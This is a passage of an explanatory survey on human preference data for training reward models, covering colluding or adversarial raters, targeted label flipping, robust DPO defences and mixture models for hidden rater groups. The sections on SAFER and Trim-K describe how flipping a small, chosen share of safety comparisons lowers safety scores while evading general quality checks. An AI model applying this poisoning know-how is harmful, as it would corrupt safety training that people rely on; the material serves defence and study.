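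But the data don't show which of these two hidden answers is the truth. An Ising model could also treat the trio's answer as the truth, explain the honest raters' agreement as a habit of voting alike, and fit the data almost as well. Someone still has to assume that the larger group is the honest one, or check a few answers. There are also a great many pairwise terms to estimate, since MultiPref's 227 raters form 25,651 pairs, and the average pair has very few rated items in common.

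*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) presents an algorithm that recovers every rater's accuracy if at least n/2 + 2 of the n raters are honest, meaning that they are better than chance and make independent errors. This holds even when all the others collude perfectly. The algorithm calculates accuracies from groups of three raters, as in the calculation for Ana, Ben and Cleo, and looks for a solution in which enough raters show no unexplained agreement with anyone. With eight raters, six must be honest, so the example with five falls one short. Adding two honest raters to that example would be enough, because seven of the ten would then be honest.

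If only half the raters are independent, two contradictory solutions can fit equally well, so a limit close to half seems unavoidable. Halving the guaranteed error takes about 256 times as many comparisons.

### Reputation scores

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) presents a method that looks for raters whose answers are unusual, without modeling the adversaries. When raters disagree on an item, each side splits one penalty point equally among its members. If six people choose A and two choose B, each A voter gets 1/6 of a point and each B voter gets 1/2. The method treats raters with a high average penalty as suspects.

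Removing up to ten suspect raters improved accuracy by 9.8% on average across five real datasets and six ways of combining votes. The method also provably finds raters who always give the same answer, if honest raters have a large enough majority.

However, it fails against the copying trio. On comparisons where the eight raters disagree, each member of the trio would average 0.20 penalty points and each honest rater 0.28. Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that organized groups can fool this version, and they offer a second one that gives the whole point to one person on each side. It chooses these people so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible. They prove that this limits the damage from colluders, but the proof assumes that every honest rater is either always right or guessing. In the example, the second version could give all eight raters the same penalty, so the penalties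 would not identify the trio.

They also prove that no method can do much better without outside information. If one rater always tells the truth and another always reverses it, no method can tell from the labels alone which is which, and k colluders can hide among k honest raters in the same way. When r honest raters label each item and the items are assigned at random, k colluders can spoil at least about k/(2r) items whatever method the company uses, so extra honest labels on each item reduce the damage.

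Those colluders know everyone else's answers and choose which items to label, as they might on a public review site. A company that assigns the work can defend against them simply by choosing raters at random. If 5% of its raters belong to a ring and it assigns four raters to each comparison, three or more ring members will label the same comparison only about once in 2,000 comparisons.

For subjective questions, Jagabathula and colleagues define the true label as the majority opinion, so careful raters with minority tastes count as outliers too.

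### Lying about a few topics

None of these methods is likely to detect an adversarial rater who is honest most of the time. For example, a rater might make 184 comparisons, about the MultiPref average, with 80% accuracy, but reverse their answers on one topic that accounts for 5% of them. Their overall accuracy would fall to 77%. That drop is about as large as the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

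Scoring each topic separately would help, but the rater has only about nine comparisons on this topic. An honest rater with 80% accuracy would get four or fewer of nine right about 2% of the time. Among MultiPref's 227 raters, that would produce four or five false alarms for every topic checked. A low score on one topic is therefore a good reason to review a rater's labels, but not to discard them.

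A few false labels can do substantial harm if they concentrate on one topic. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. Reversing a small, deliberately chosen share of the labels substantially lowered the models' safety scores but barely changed their scores for ordinary chat. Gao and colleagues found that random flips did limited harm until they reached about 30% of labels. A company that only measures how many labels are wrong, or only tests general quality, could therefore miss the problem. Shi and colleagues also used their method to remove a small set of comparisons that did least to support safety, which improved the safety scores.

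### Training that tolerates flipped labels

If a company can't find the false labels, it can try to limit their effect on the model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyze how each comparison updates a model's parameters during DPO training. In a simplified model, which scores responses by adding up weighted features, flipping a label changes the update by an amount that depends only on how different the two responses are. A company can therefore rank its comparisons by how much damage a false label could do, without knowing which labels are false.

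Their method, Trim-K, removes the K most dangerous comparisons before training, where K is the largest number of false labels that the company expects. A softer version keeps them but reduces their weight. For any set of up to K flipped labels, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average push can differ from what clean data would give. One part of the limit accounts for the good data that trimming removes, and another accounts for the false labels that remain.

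The guarantee is weak when many labels are false. With N comparisons, a simple upper bound on the first part is 4βK/N, where β is a DPO setting. This bound is 0.04β when K is 1% of N and rises to 1.2β at 30%, while the strongest push any single comparison can give is 2β. If the company sets K too low, the guarantee doesn't hold.

The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The team measured how far each trained model's probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means identical. When the flips hit the most dangerous comparisons, plain DPO scored 0.155, the softer method 0.064 and Trim-K 0.018. But this is close to the best case for Trim-K, because it removes the same comparisons that the attack changed.

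Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular outcome. The distance was 0.118 with trimming and 0.130 for a version of DPO that had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model but no trimming. Across three datasets, the penalized versions of both methods beat plain DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were false. When fewer labels were false, the defense could do more harm than the attack.

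That is a serious limitation, since a real saboteur would probably control far fewer than 20% of the labels. The method also doesn't use rater IDs, so it can be used on datasets that lack them, such as HH-RLHF, but it can't take into account that false labels tend to come from the same few people.

### Why exaggeration pays

A rater with sincere preferences can still gain by misreporting some of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, a pooled model ranks responses by how often they win on average, a voting rule called Borda count. Voters can manipulate this rule.

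Suppose five raters compare three responses. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A beats B 60% of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 80%. B averages 70%, so A comes first. Now suppose the two raters who prefer B lie only about A and C, claiming that C is better. A's average drops to 60%, and B wins with 70%, although most raters still prefer A to B.

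Fitting a separate reward model for each rater doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters. We can picture one as caring only about brevity and the other only about detail. The first response is worth 1/2 to each rater. The second is worth 3/4 to the rater who likes brevity and nothing to the other. If both are honest, the first response wins with a total of 1 against 3/4. But if the rater who likes brevity also pretends to hate detail, the apparent totals become 1/2 and 3/4, and the second response wins.

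In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else. Most paid crowdworkers probably don't care enough about the finished chatbot to rate strategically, but users of a public arena or members of a panel on a political topic might.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, or 20% for five raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can turn out badly for most people. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and a company should not expect it on a typical dataset.

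Their alternative is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of a response, then takes the median for each feature, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If five raters give length a value of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, both the mean and the median are 1. If the last rater claims 13 instead of 3, the mean rises to 3 but the median stays at 1.

Under some extra assumptions about which responses the model can produce, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

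√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, leaving out constants and logarithms. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second. With ten features and MultiPref's 227 raters, it would take about 515,000 comparisons per rater just to bring the second term down to 1, and the real average is 184. Actual losses could be much smaller than this limit, but the theorem doesn't show that they would be.

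The median resists exaggeration because it does not account for how strongly raters feel. If three raters slightly favor longer responses and two strongly object to them, the median favors longer responses, even if the two are telling the truth.

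## How are hidden groups of raters found?

A rater who objects to a long response in one comparison will probably object to long responses in others. A statistical model can use such patterns to sort raters into groups without any other information about them. The usual choice is a mixture model, which assumes that each rater belongs to one of a few hidden groups and that raters in the same group share one set of preferences.

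### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

In a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each type k has its own scores r_k and makes up a share π(k) of the raters. If we knew a rater's type, the ordinary formula would give the chance of each choice. Since we don't, we average over the types:

P(all of rater i's choices) = sum over types k of π(k) × [product over i's comparisons of σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected))]

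The model multiplies the probabilities of a rater's choices before summing over types because each rater keeps the same type throughout. Ten choices by one person therefore give stronger evidence about that person's type than one choice from each of ten people gives about any of theirs. Dawid-Skene treats the answer to each comparison as hidden, but here the hidden variable is the rater's type, so a rater who keeps voting against the majority isn't necessarily wrong.

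Suppose two types are equally common and every comparison is between a long response and a short one. Type 1 picks the long response with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.3. If a rater picks the long response in four of five comparisons, the probability of those choices is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082 under type 1 and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0057 under type 2. The chance that the rater belongs to type 1 is therefore

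0.082 / (0.082 + 0.0057) = 94%

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, one that picks the long response 80% of the time and one that picks it 30% of the time. If a rater made only one comparison and picked the long response, the probability that they belong to the first type is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If we assigned each rater to their more probable type, we would misplace 25% of raters who made one comparison, 11% of those who made five, and fewer than 1% of those who made 20.

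The example assumes that the types differ on every comparison, so in practice even MultiPref's average of 184 judgments per rater may be too few to identify a rater's type. If each type would pick response A 80% of the time, the rater's choice doesn't change the odds of the rater being either type. Meta's team found that ordinary model responses differ little in the values they express, so most comparisons in a typical dataset may reveal almost nothing about a rater's type.

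### EM-DPO, step by step

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) fits a mixture of this kind with an algorithm called EM-DPO. The algorithm trains one language model per type of rater and uses DPO's scores from that model as the type's scores. It takes a starting model, a number of types K, and comparisons that record who made them.

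1. Make K copies of the starting model and give each type a share π(k) of 1/K.
2. For each rater i and type k, calculate the probability γ(i, k) that the rater belongs to the type:

   γ(i, k) = π(k) × [product over i's comparisons of P_k(i's choice)] / [the same quantity summed over all types]

Here P_k is the probability that type k's model gives to the choice under the DPO formula.
3. Set each type's share π(k) to the average of γ(i, k) over all raters.
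4. Train each type's model with DPO on all raters' comparisons, weighting each of rater i's comparisons by γ(i, k).
5. Return to step 2 with the new shares and models.

Step 2 is the calculation from the example. In step 4, the rater with a 94% chance of belonging to type 1 has weight 0.94 in that type's model and 0.06 in the other. A rater with only one comparison has weights 0.73 and 0.27, so a rater we know little about influences the two models more evenly.

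EM can't separate raters when all the types start out identical, so the algorithm would get stuck if step 1 were followed literally. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by taking the first assignments from K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

Step 2 also ignores which prompts a rater saw. This is justified if the company assigns prompts at random, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume, but PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts.

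### How well did EM-DPO recover known groups?

The team tested EM-DPO on simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using each country's answers to opinion polls. The training set had 1,500 raters with 32 questions each. The table shows how often the models predicted the choices of new raters from each country.

| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
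| One pooled model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| K-means, then DPO on each cluster | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with the true countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO helped most with Britain, the smallest group, but its average accuracy was only half a point above the pooled model's. Even knowing the true countries added just one point, so there was little for any method to gain here. The comparison also favors EM-DPO over K-means, because the team used the best-performing model for each country, and EM-DPO had four models to choose from while K-means had two.

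EM-DPO did better on the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, beating even the models trained with the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found structure within the countries. But all the simulated raters from a given country drew their answers from the same distribution, so there was no such structure to find. Longer training is a likelier explanation, since EM-DPO trained its models over five rounds. None of these figures measures how many raters ended up in the right group.

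In a harder test, simulated raters had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each rater made a single choice. Models trained with the true personalities predicted the two opposed groups' choices 76% and 77% of the time. EM-DPO managed 52% and 55%, about the same as the pooled model's 53% and 51%. It reached 58% for both groups when each rater picked the best of three responses instead of two. (The team proves that one two-way choice per rater can never reveal such opposites, however many raters there are.)

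### How many comparisons does clustering need?

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for finding groups among raters who all compare items from the same list. The algorithm first counts each rater's net wins for each item, which are the times the rater chose the item minus the times the rater rejected it. It then groups raters with similar counts and fits one Bradley-Terry model to each group.

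Each rater can be described by a net-win count for every item, which is the number of times the rater chose the item minus the number of times they rejected it. With 1,200 items, there are 719,400 possible pairs but only 1,200 net-win counts per rater. Two raters who never judged the same pair can still look similar if both favored the same items. In simulations with 1,200 raters and 1,200 items, clustering raters by these counts worked far better than clustering them by their raw comparisons.

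Wu and colleagues prove that when there are about as many raters as items, each rater needs to make roughly r² comparisons, multiplied by logarithmic factors, where r is the number of rater types. Doubling the number of types therefore requires about four times as many comparisons from each rater.

The constants in the proof are too large to use for planning. For n raters of r equally common types and no more than n items, the condition works out at about

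256 × r² × log(number of items) × (log n)²

comparisons per rater. With 1,200 raters, 1,200 items and two types, that is about 365,000 comparisons each, or half of all possible pairs, and the theorem still allows 14% of raters to end up in the wrong group. With three types, it requires more pairs than exist.

Net wins are useless for responses that appear in only one comparison, as many do in preference datasets. Methods can use features of the responses instead. A simple method, which *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) includes as a baseline, fits a small regression for each rater that predicts their choices from these features, then runs K-means on the regression weights to group the raters. For chatbot responses, the features might be length, formality or the number of links.

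### How hard clustering finds groups in noise

EM-DPO splits each rater's weight between groups. Hard clustering, used in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), is simpler and puts each rater entirely in the best-fitting group. The choice makes little difference for raters with many informative comparisons, but for raters with few, hard clustering treats chance patterns in their choices as real preferences.

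Suppose there are no types and every rater flips a coin in five comparisons between a long and a short response. Hard clustering with two groups puts everyone with three or more long choices in one group and the rest in the other. One group then appears to prefer the long response 69% of the time and the other 31%. With 184 comparisons each, the same raters would form groups at 53% and 47%, much closer to the true rate of 50%. A soft mixture with enough raters would give both groups rates near 50%, or leave one almost empty.

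One can check whether the groups reflect real differences between raters by forming them from half of each rater's comparisons and seeing whether they help predict the other half. If the raters had chosen by coin flip, the groups wouldn't help. Measuring how compact and well separated the groups are isn't a useful check, because dividing raters by their results separates them even if they answered at random.

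### Groups that reflect topics or response length

That check won't catch every false group, because some patterns repeat without reflecting any difference between people. Suppose everyone likes long answers to coding questions and short answers to personal ones. Half the raters only ask about code, so they pick the long response 80% of the time, while the others only ask personal questions and pick it 30% of the time. A mixture model fitted only to length would find the two types from the earlier example and assign nearly every rater to one of them with high confidence. But the groups differ only in the questions they ask, so raters who swapped questions would also switch groups.

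A model that takes the prompts as input can in principle avoid this mistake, since a single set of scores could favor long answers for code and short ones elsewhere. With limited data, though, two specialized models may still predict better than one general model, and the mixture will then split the raters by topic. The K-means baseline for EM-DPO seems especially prone to this, because it groups people by the average embedding of the texts they preferred, and those texts reflect what they asked about. Giving everyone the same mix of prompts would remove most of the problem.

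Length is harder to deal with. Some people want detailed answers, so a group that favors long responses may reflect a real preference. But raters who always click the longer response without reading it would end up in the same group.

### MiCRo: mixing by prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, build the prompt into the mixture. The types' shares now depend on the prompt x:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = sum over types k of π(k, given x) × σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

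A small network called a router calculates the shares from the prompt. The scores come from separate output layers, or heads, on top of a single fixed reward model. During training, a penalty pushes the shares towards equality so that no head dominates.

This formula has no product over a rater's comparisons because MiCRo treats each comparison separately. It doesn't use rater IDs, so it could be applied even to HH-RLHF, but it groups comparisons rather than people. The same person might match one head when asking for a joke and another when asking for medical facts.

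The HelpSteer2 and RPR datasets rate responses on 14 attributes in all, such as verbosity, humor and factual accuracy. To train MiCRo, Shen and colleagues turned the ratings for each attribute into comparisons and pooled them, so the "subpopulations" they wanted to recover were attributes rather than groups of raters. On average, the best head for each attribute agreed with its ratings 81% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 92% on RPR, compared with 76% and 66% for a single reward model. A mixture with the same weights for every prompt came within about one point of MiCRo on HelpSteer2 and about five on RPR.

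Picking the best head for each attribute requires knowing the right answers. In the second stage of training, the router learns which heads to use from 50 examples per attribute. Each prompt includes a description of what the user wants. For each example, the router raises the shares of the heads that predicted the choice well, much as EM-DPO's step 2 does for a rater. After this stage, accuracy was 78% on HelpSteer2 and 82% on RPR.

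The large gain on RPR partly reflects a weak baseline. A single reward model scored 78% on RPR when trained only on HelpSteer2, but only 66% when trained on RPR itself. MiCRo is good at separating the qualities that people look for in a response, but these tests don't show whether different people want different ones.

### LoRe: a few shared directions of taste

A small set of types can't describe everyone. As Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, point out, models trained for a fixed set of types do badly on new people whose preferences match none of them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, replace the types with a few scoring functions that all raters share. Each rater has a personal set of weights w, and the rater's score for a response is a weighted sum:

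r_i(response) = w_i1 × R_1(response) + w_i2 × R_2(response) + ...

For example, R_1 might measure detail and R_2 brevity. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for brevity, and response B scores 1 and 2. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 1.6 points and B 1.2, and prefers A 60% of the time. A rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives A 0.6 and B 1.7, and prefers A only 25% of the time. If every rater had a weight of 1 on one function and 0 on the others, LoRe would be a model with discrete types.

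LoRe learns the shared functions and the weights together by maximizing the probability of the raters' choices. The learned functions have no labels and may not correspond to a simple quality like "detail". For a new rater, LoRe keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far less data than training a new reward model.

In LoRe, a rater's weights on the shared functions can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a rater can't dislike something that one function rewards unless another function rewards the opposite. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) removes this restriction so that raters can oppose each other directly. Neither version has a separate term for carelessness, so if two functions are opposites, a rater who clicks at random will look like someone who values both equally.

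Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on new raters, using a few comparisons to set each person's weights. The table gives the share of the raters' other choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons used per new rater | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | Simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TLDR (summaries) | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
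| PRISM | Real | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is close to a best case, because the simulated raters' scores were themselves weighted sums of ten reward models. On Reddit TLDR, the only one of the three datasets with many comparisons from each real person, the gain was just over two points.

The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprising, since we can learn so little about a person from four comparisons. I suspect much of it comes from a weak pooled model, which had to fit 4,096 numbers to about 2,500 comparisons. Raj's shared reward model ordered 68.3% of PRISM pairs correctly without any personal information, although he may have used different pairs. But LoRe's accuracy rose with more comparisons from each new rater, so some of the gain probably comes from personalization. Giving every new rater the average weights would show how much.

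Other methods, such as PAL, have done well in one test and badly in another. PAL describes each rater as a blend of several prototype raters. In the PRISM test, it correctly predicted 70.8% of choices for raters it had trained on but only 59.0% for new ones, worse than the pooled model. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), PAL's accuracy was between 49% and 51% in three subject areas, no better than chance, while a pooled model scored 58% to 61%.

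### Choosing the number of groups

A mixture with more types always fits its training data at least as well as one with fewer, so we can't use that fit to determine how many types there are. Researchers usually try several numbers and keep the one whose mixture best predicts comparisons left out of training. Bose and colleagues chose the number of shared functions this way, trying values from 2 to 50.

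Assuming slightly too many groups is usually safer than assuming too few. Wu and colleagues simulated 120 raters who each made about 357 comparisons. With too few groups, the algorithm merged raters who disagreed, and the errors were large. One or two extra groups did little harm, and when all the raters had the same preferences, even six groups hardly increased the error. Far too many groups left too few raters in each for accurate estimates. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping where adding one more group changes the estimated scores least.

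Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types for both datasets because the score gaps peaked at that number or barely grew beyond it. But the personality dataset contained only three types. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of types changed. Their method also needs a validation set with many comparisons from a small but varied group of raters, which is hard to assemble if you don't yet know how raters vary.

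The number of types chosen for a mixture model is a poor estimate of how many kinds of people exist. If tastes vary continuously, the mixture will divide them into as many types as the data can support, and a larger dataset will support more. Memory and compute also affect the choice, since EM-DPO stores and trains a separate language model for each type.

### Getting stuck

The algorithms can also stop at a poor grouping. The standard remedy is to run them from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), for example, starts each group's preferences at a random point near the pooled estimate. Restarting EM-DPO takes a lot of computation because every run trains K language models for several rounds. Finding the groups with small reward models and training the language models once at the end would take less computation.

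Chidambaram and colleagues suggest starting from raters' demographics instead. This could work well if demographics predict preferences. But an algorithm that starts from demographic groups may stop near them, so a match between the final groups and demographics would be only weak evidence that preferences divide along demographic lines.

### Do the groups match demographics?

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, grouped raters without using demographics. A language model read some of each person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model learned to predict ratings from these descriptions. To form groups, the team searched 100 descriptions for the two, four or eight that best predicted ratings when each rater was assigned the one that fit them most closely. Raters don't need to have judged the same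 items, because the second model can apply a description to any item.

Two groups captured about half of what could be learned about individual raters from their ratings in OpinionQA, a US political survey, and 60% in DICES, where people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic. With eight groups, predictions were about as good as with a separate description for each person. Groups captured much less in datasets on hate speech and moral judgments.

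The OpinionQA groups closely matched political ideology. One consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method wasn't given anyone's stated ideology. Four such groups still predicted answers better than stated ideology did. This is evidence that the method can find real groups, but one would most expect groups to match a demographic question in a political survey.

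In DICES, the groups were spread almost evenly across every demographic category. The two-group version mainly separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people who were sensitive to it. Demographics added little to predictions in any dataset except OpinionQA. *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (2024) reports a similar result outside AI, with four groups of students that showed no significant link to gender or age. A company that balances its raters by age, gender and country may therefore still hire too few people from one of the hidden groups.

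For PRISM, the descriptions contrasted people who appreciate simplicity with people who appreciate "nuanced and comprehensive answers". This again looks like a preference about length, though the results were noisy because the dataset is small. Participants also chose their own topics, so some may simply have asked questions that needed longer answers.

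## Can the data show whether a dissenting rater is wrong or different?

Suppose 70% of raters share one set of preferences, and the other 30% hold the opposite view on half of all comparisons. Everyone is equally careful and reports their own preference 90% of the time. A reliability model that treats the majority's view as the truth will estimate that majority raters are 90% accurate. Minority raters match the majority's view 90% of the time on the half where the two groups agree, but only 10% of the time on the other half, so their estimated accuracy is 50%.

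A coin-flipper would get the same score. Dawid-Skene would give the minority's votes a weight of zero, even on the comparisons where their judgment is as good as anyone's. But if minority raters judged the same comparisons again, they would repeat their answers 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), as often as majority raters. A coin-flipper would repeat only 50% of theirs. If a company shows each rater 20 comparisons twice and requires at least 14 matching answers, about 5% of minority raters will fail and about 6% of coin-flippers will pass.

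Minority raters also agree with each other on 82% of comparisons, whereas coin-flippers agree with each other on half. Dawid-Skene can't use this agreement because it assumes that raters' errors are unrelated, but a mixture model can. The agreement is useful only if the dissenters share a view and have judged enough similar comparisons. Raters who paste their tasks into the same chatbot would also agree with each other.

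### What anonymous votes leave open

Without rater IDs, neither clue is available. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, for each pair of responses to a prompt, such data encode only the probability that the first response wins. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds the scores whose predictions come closest to those probabilities. More votes make the estimates of the probabilities more precise but add no other information.

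Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what could lie behind that one number. In their model, a rater can prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, and a rater with no preference flips a fair coin when forced to choose. Count these answers as +1, −1 and 0, and let m be the average answer a rater would give to the same comparison over many attempts. Each comparison then has three properties:

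- μ, the average of m over all raters, is the overall preference.
- τ, the variance of m between raters, is the persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that are really "no preference".

Anonymous forced choices determine μ, because the share of votes for A is (1 + μ) / 2. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that the same votes fit any values of τ and α that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

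In the opening example, the majority's preferred response gets 66% of the votes on a contested comparison, so μ is 0.32. The true τ is 0.54. But the votes would look the same if τ were 0 and every rater chose that response 66% of the time, or if τ were 0.90 because 66% of raters always chose it and the rest never did. They would also look the same if 68% of raters had no preference and the other 32% always chose it.

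When the votes split evenly, three very different explanations fit equally well.

| Cause of an even split | Votes for A | Same rater gives a different answer on a repeat | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firmly opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| General indifference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A company might want to average out the disagreement in the first case, train separate models in the second, and ask a better question in the third. No statistical test can distinguish these cases using only the votes, because all three produce the same data.

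The assumption that indifferent raters choose by a fair coin flip is optimistic. If they tend to click on the left or pick the longer response, the votes don't even determine μ.

### What repeats and an abstain option add

Repeats isolate the persistent part of the disagreement through a simple formula:

disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = τ / 2

This follows from coding the two possible votes as +1 and −1 and multiplying pairs of votes. The average product is m² for two votes by the same rater and μ² for two votes by different raters. The average of m² over all raters, minus μ², is the variance τ. The 2 appears because the chance of disagreement is half of 1 minus the average product.

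On a contested comparison in the example, two raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.449. A single rater asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The gap is 0.269, so τ is 0.54. On an uncontested comparison, both probabilities are 0.18 and the gap is zero. The gap would also be zero if every rater chose the more popular response 66% of the time, because both probabilities would be 0.449.

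Measuring τ for one comparison takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated comparisons with high persistent disagreement, high indifference or neither, and tested whether a simple rule could tell them apart. For one of these comparisons, their theorem requires about 9,000 repeats, 36,000 anonymous votes and 570 votes with an abstain option for 95% confidence. Far fewer were enough in the simulation, which used 512 anonymous votes, at most 64 repeats and at most 64 votes with an abstain option per comparison. MultiPref, however, has only four votes per comparison. The team also generated the data from the same model they used in the proofs, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with real people.

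Measuring persistent disagreement across a whole dataset is much cheaper. In the example, different raters disagree on 31% of comparisons, and raters disagree with themselves on 18% when they repeat a comparison. With 500 repeats and 500 pairs of votes by different raters, a company could measure this 13-point gap with a standard error of about three points. The result would show whether the dataset contains much persistent disagreement, but not which comparisons cause it. Grouping the repeats by topic would help identify them.

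The calculation should use pairs of votes, because squaring the average of a few votes to estimate μ² underestimates τ, by as much as 0.25 when each comparison has four votes.

An abstain option measures α directly, as the share of raters who use it. It can't separate opposed camps from random variation, because half the raters choose each response in both cases. A company therefore needs repeats as well. The option also lumps together people who like both responses equally, people who find them impossible to compare and people who refuse to answer. A hurried rater may use it just to finish sooner.

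### Why three-way choices reveal opposite tastes

If each rater makes only one choice, repeats are impossible. The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that a single two-way choice per rater can hide a complete split takes only one line. Suppose half of the raters have one taste and half have exactly the opposite taste, so that a pair of responses with a score difference of x for the first group has a difference of −x for the second. The share of votes for the first response is

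½ σ(x) + ½ σ(−x) = ½

because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). This holds for every pair of responses, however strong the tastes are. The data would look as if everyone had flipped a coin.

Asking raters to pick the best of three responses solves the problem. Suppose half of the raters want long answers and half want short ones. A long, a medium and a short response score 2, 0 and −2 for the first group and the reverse for the second. In two-way comparisons, each response beats each of the others half the time. In a three-way choice, the first group picks the long response 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. The second group does the opposite, so the medium response gets only 12% of all votes, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random.

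The medium response loses because it is nearly everyone's second choice. If everybody disliked it, it would also lose most of its two-way comparisons.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem to show that choices among three responses reveal the whole distribution of raters' tastes. The theorem assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and formality, and that the responses vary enough in every feature. It also assumes that raters' tastes are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see, which is unlikely for PRISM, where raters wrote their own prompts. In this model, someone who clicks at random has a weight of zero on every feature, so the distribution would also show how many raters click at random.

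In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a model in which people's scores follow bell curves and may be correlated, so that liking one response can predict liking another. They prove that two-way choices can never determine the correlations. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With three responses, the model has four unknown numbers once we fix the scale, but two-way choices provide only three. Vote shares from three-way choices add two more, and the team proves that these five numbers are enough to determine the model.

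The amount of data required grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, which the team shows is close to the best possible. However, the bound also contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the chance of each ranking of three responses. Since there are six rankings, γ is at most 1/6, so this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The theorem is therefore little help in deciding how many votes a company should collect.

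One three-way choice per rater can show that opposite tastes lie behind the votes, but not that they belong to different people. If every rater wanted long answers on some days and short ones on others, the votes would look the same as if there were two groups with fixed tastes. Distinguishing these cases requires several choices from the same rater.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that two-way comparisons are enough if each rater makes many varied ones. Each rater must make at least as many comparisons as the reward model has features. For a model with 4,096 features, such as the pooled one in the LoRe experiments, that is about 22 times as many as the average MultiPref rater made.

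### How far assumptions can replace richer data

We can learn more from anonymous two-way votes if we assume that different comparisons are connected. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study a mixture of two types of rater who judge the same items, each type following its own Bradley-Terry model. They prove that with at least five items, the vote shares determine both types' scores and the size of each type, except in special cases that randomly chosen scores would almost never produce.

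Five items are enough because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of scores. Four items give six vote shares, one per pair, but the model has seven unknowns (three score differences for each type, plus the share of raters in the first type). Five items give ten vote shares for nine unknowns.

This is consistent with the proof by Saravanan and colleagues, which treats each comparison separately. Zhang and colleagues assume that there are exactly two types and that each type's scores for five items explain its choices on all ten pairs. If either assumption is wrong, the calculation can still produce two types that don't exist.

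An even split between opposite tastes is one of the special cases, and cases close to it are nearly as difficult. If 51% of raters have one taste and 49% have the opposite, every vote share lies within one percentage point of 50%. Measuring a pair's share with a standard error of half a point would take about 10,000 votes, and the calculation would then have to recover nine unknowns from ten such small differences from 50%. Preference datasets also rarely contain votes on all ten pairs of five responses to one prompt.

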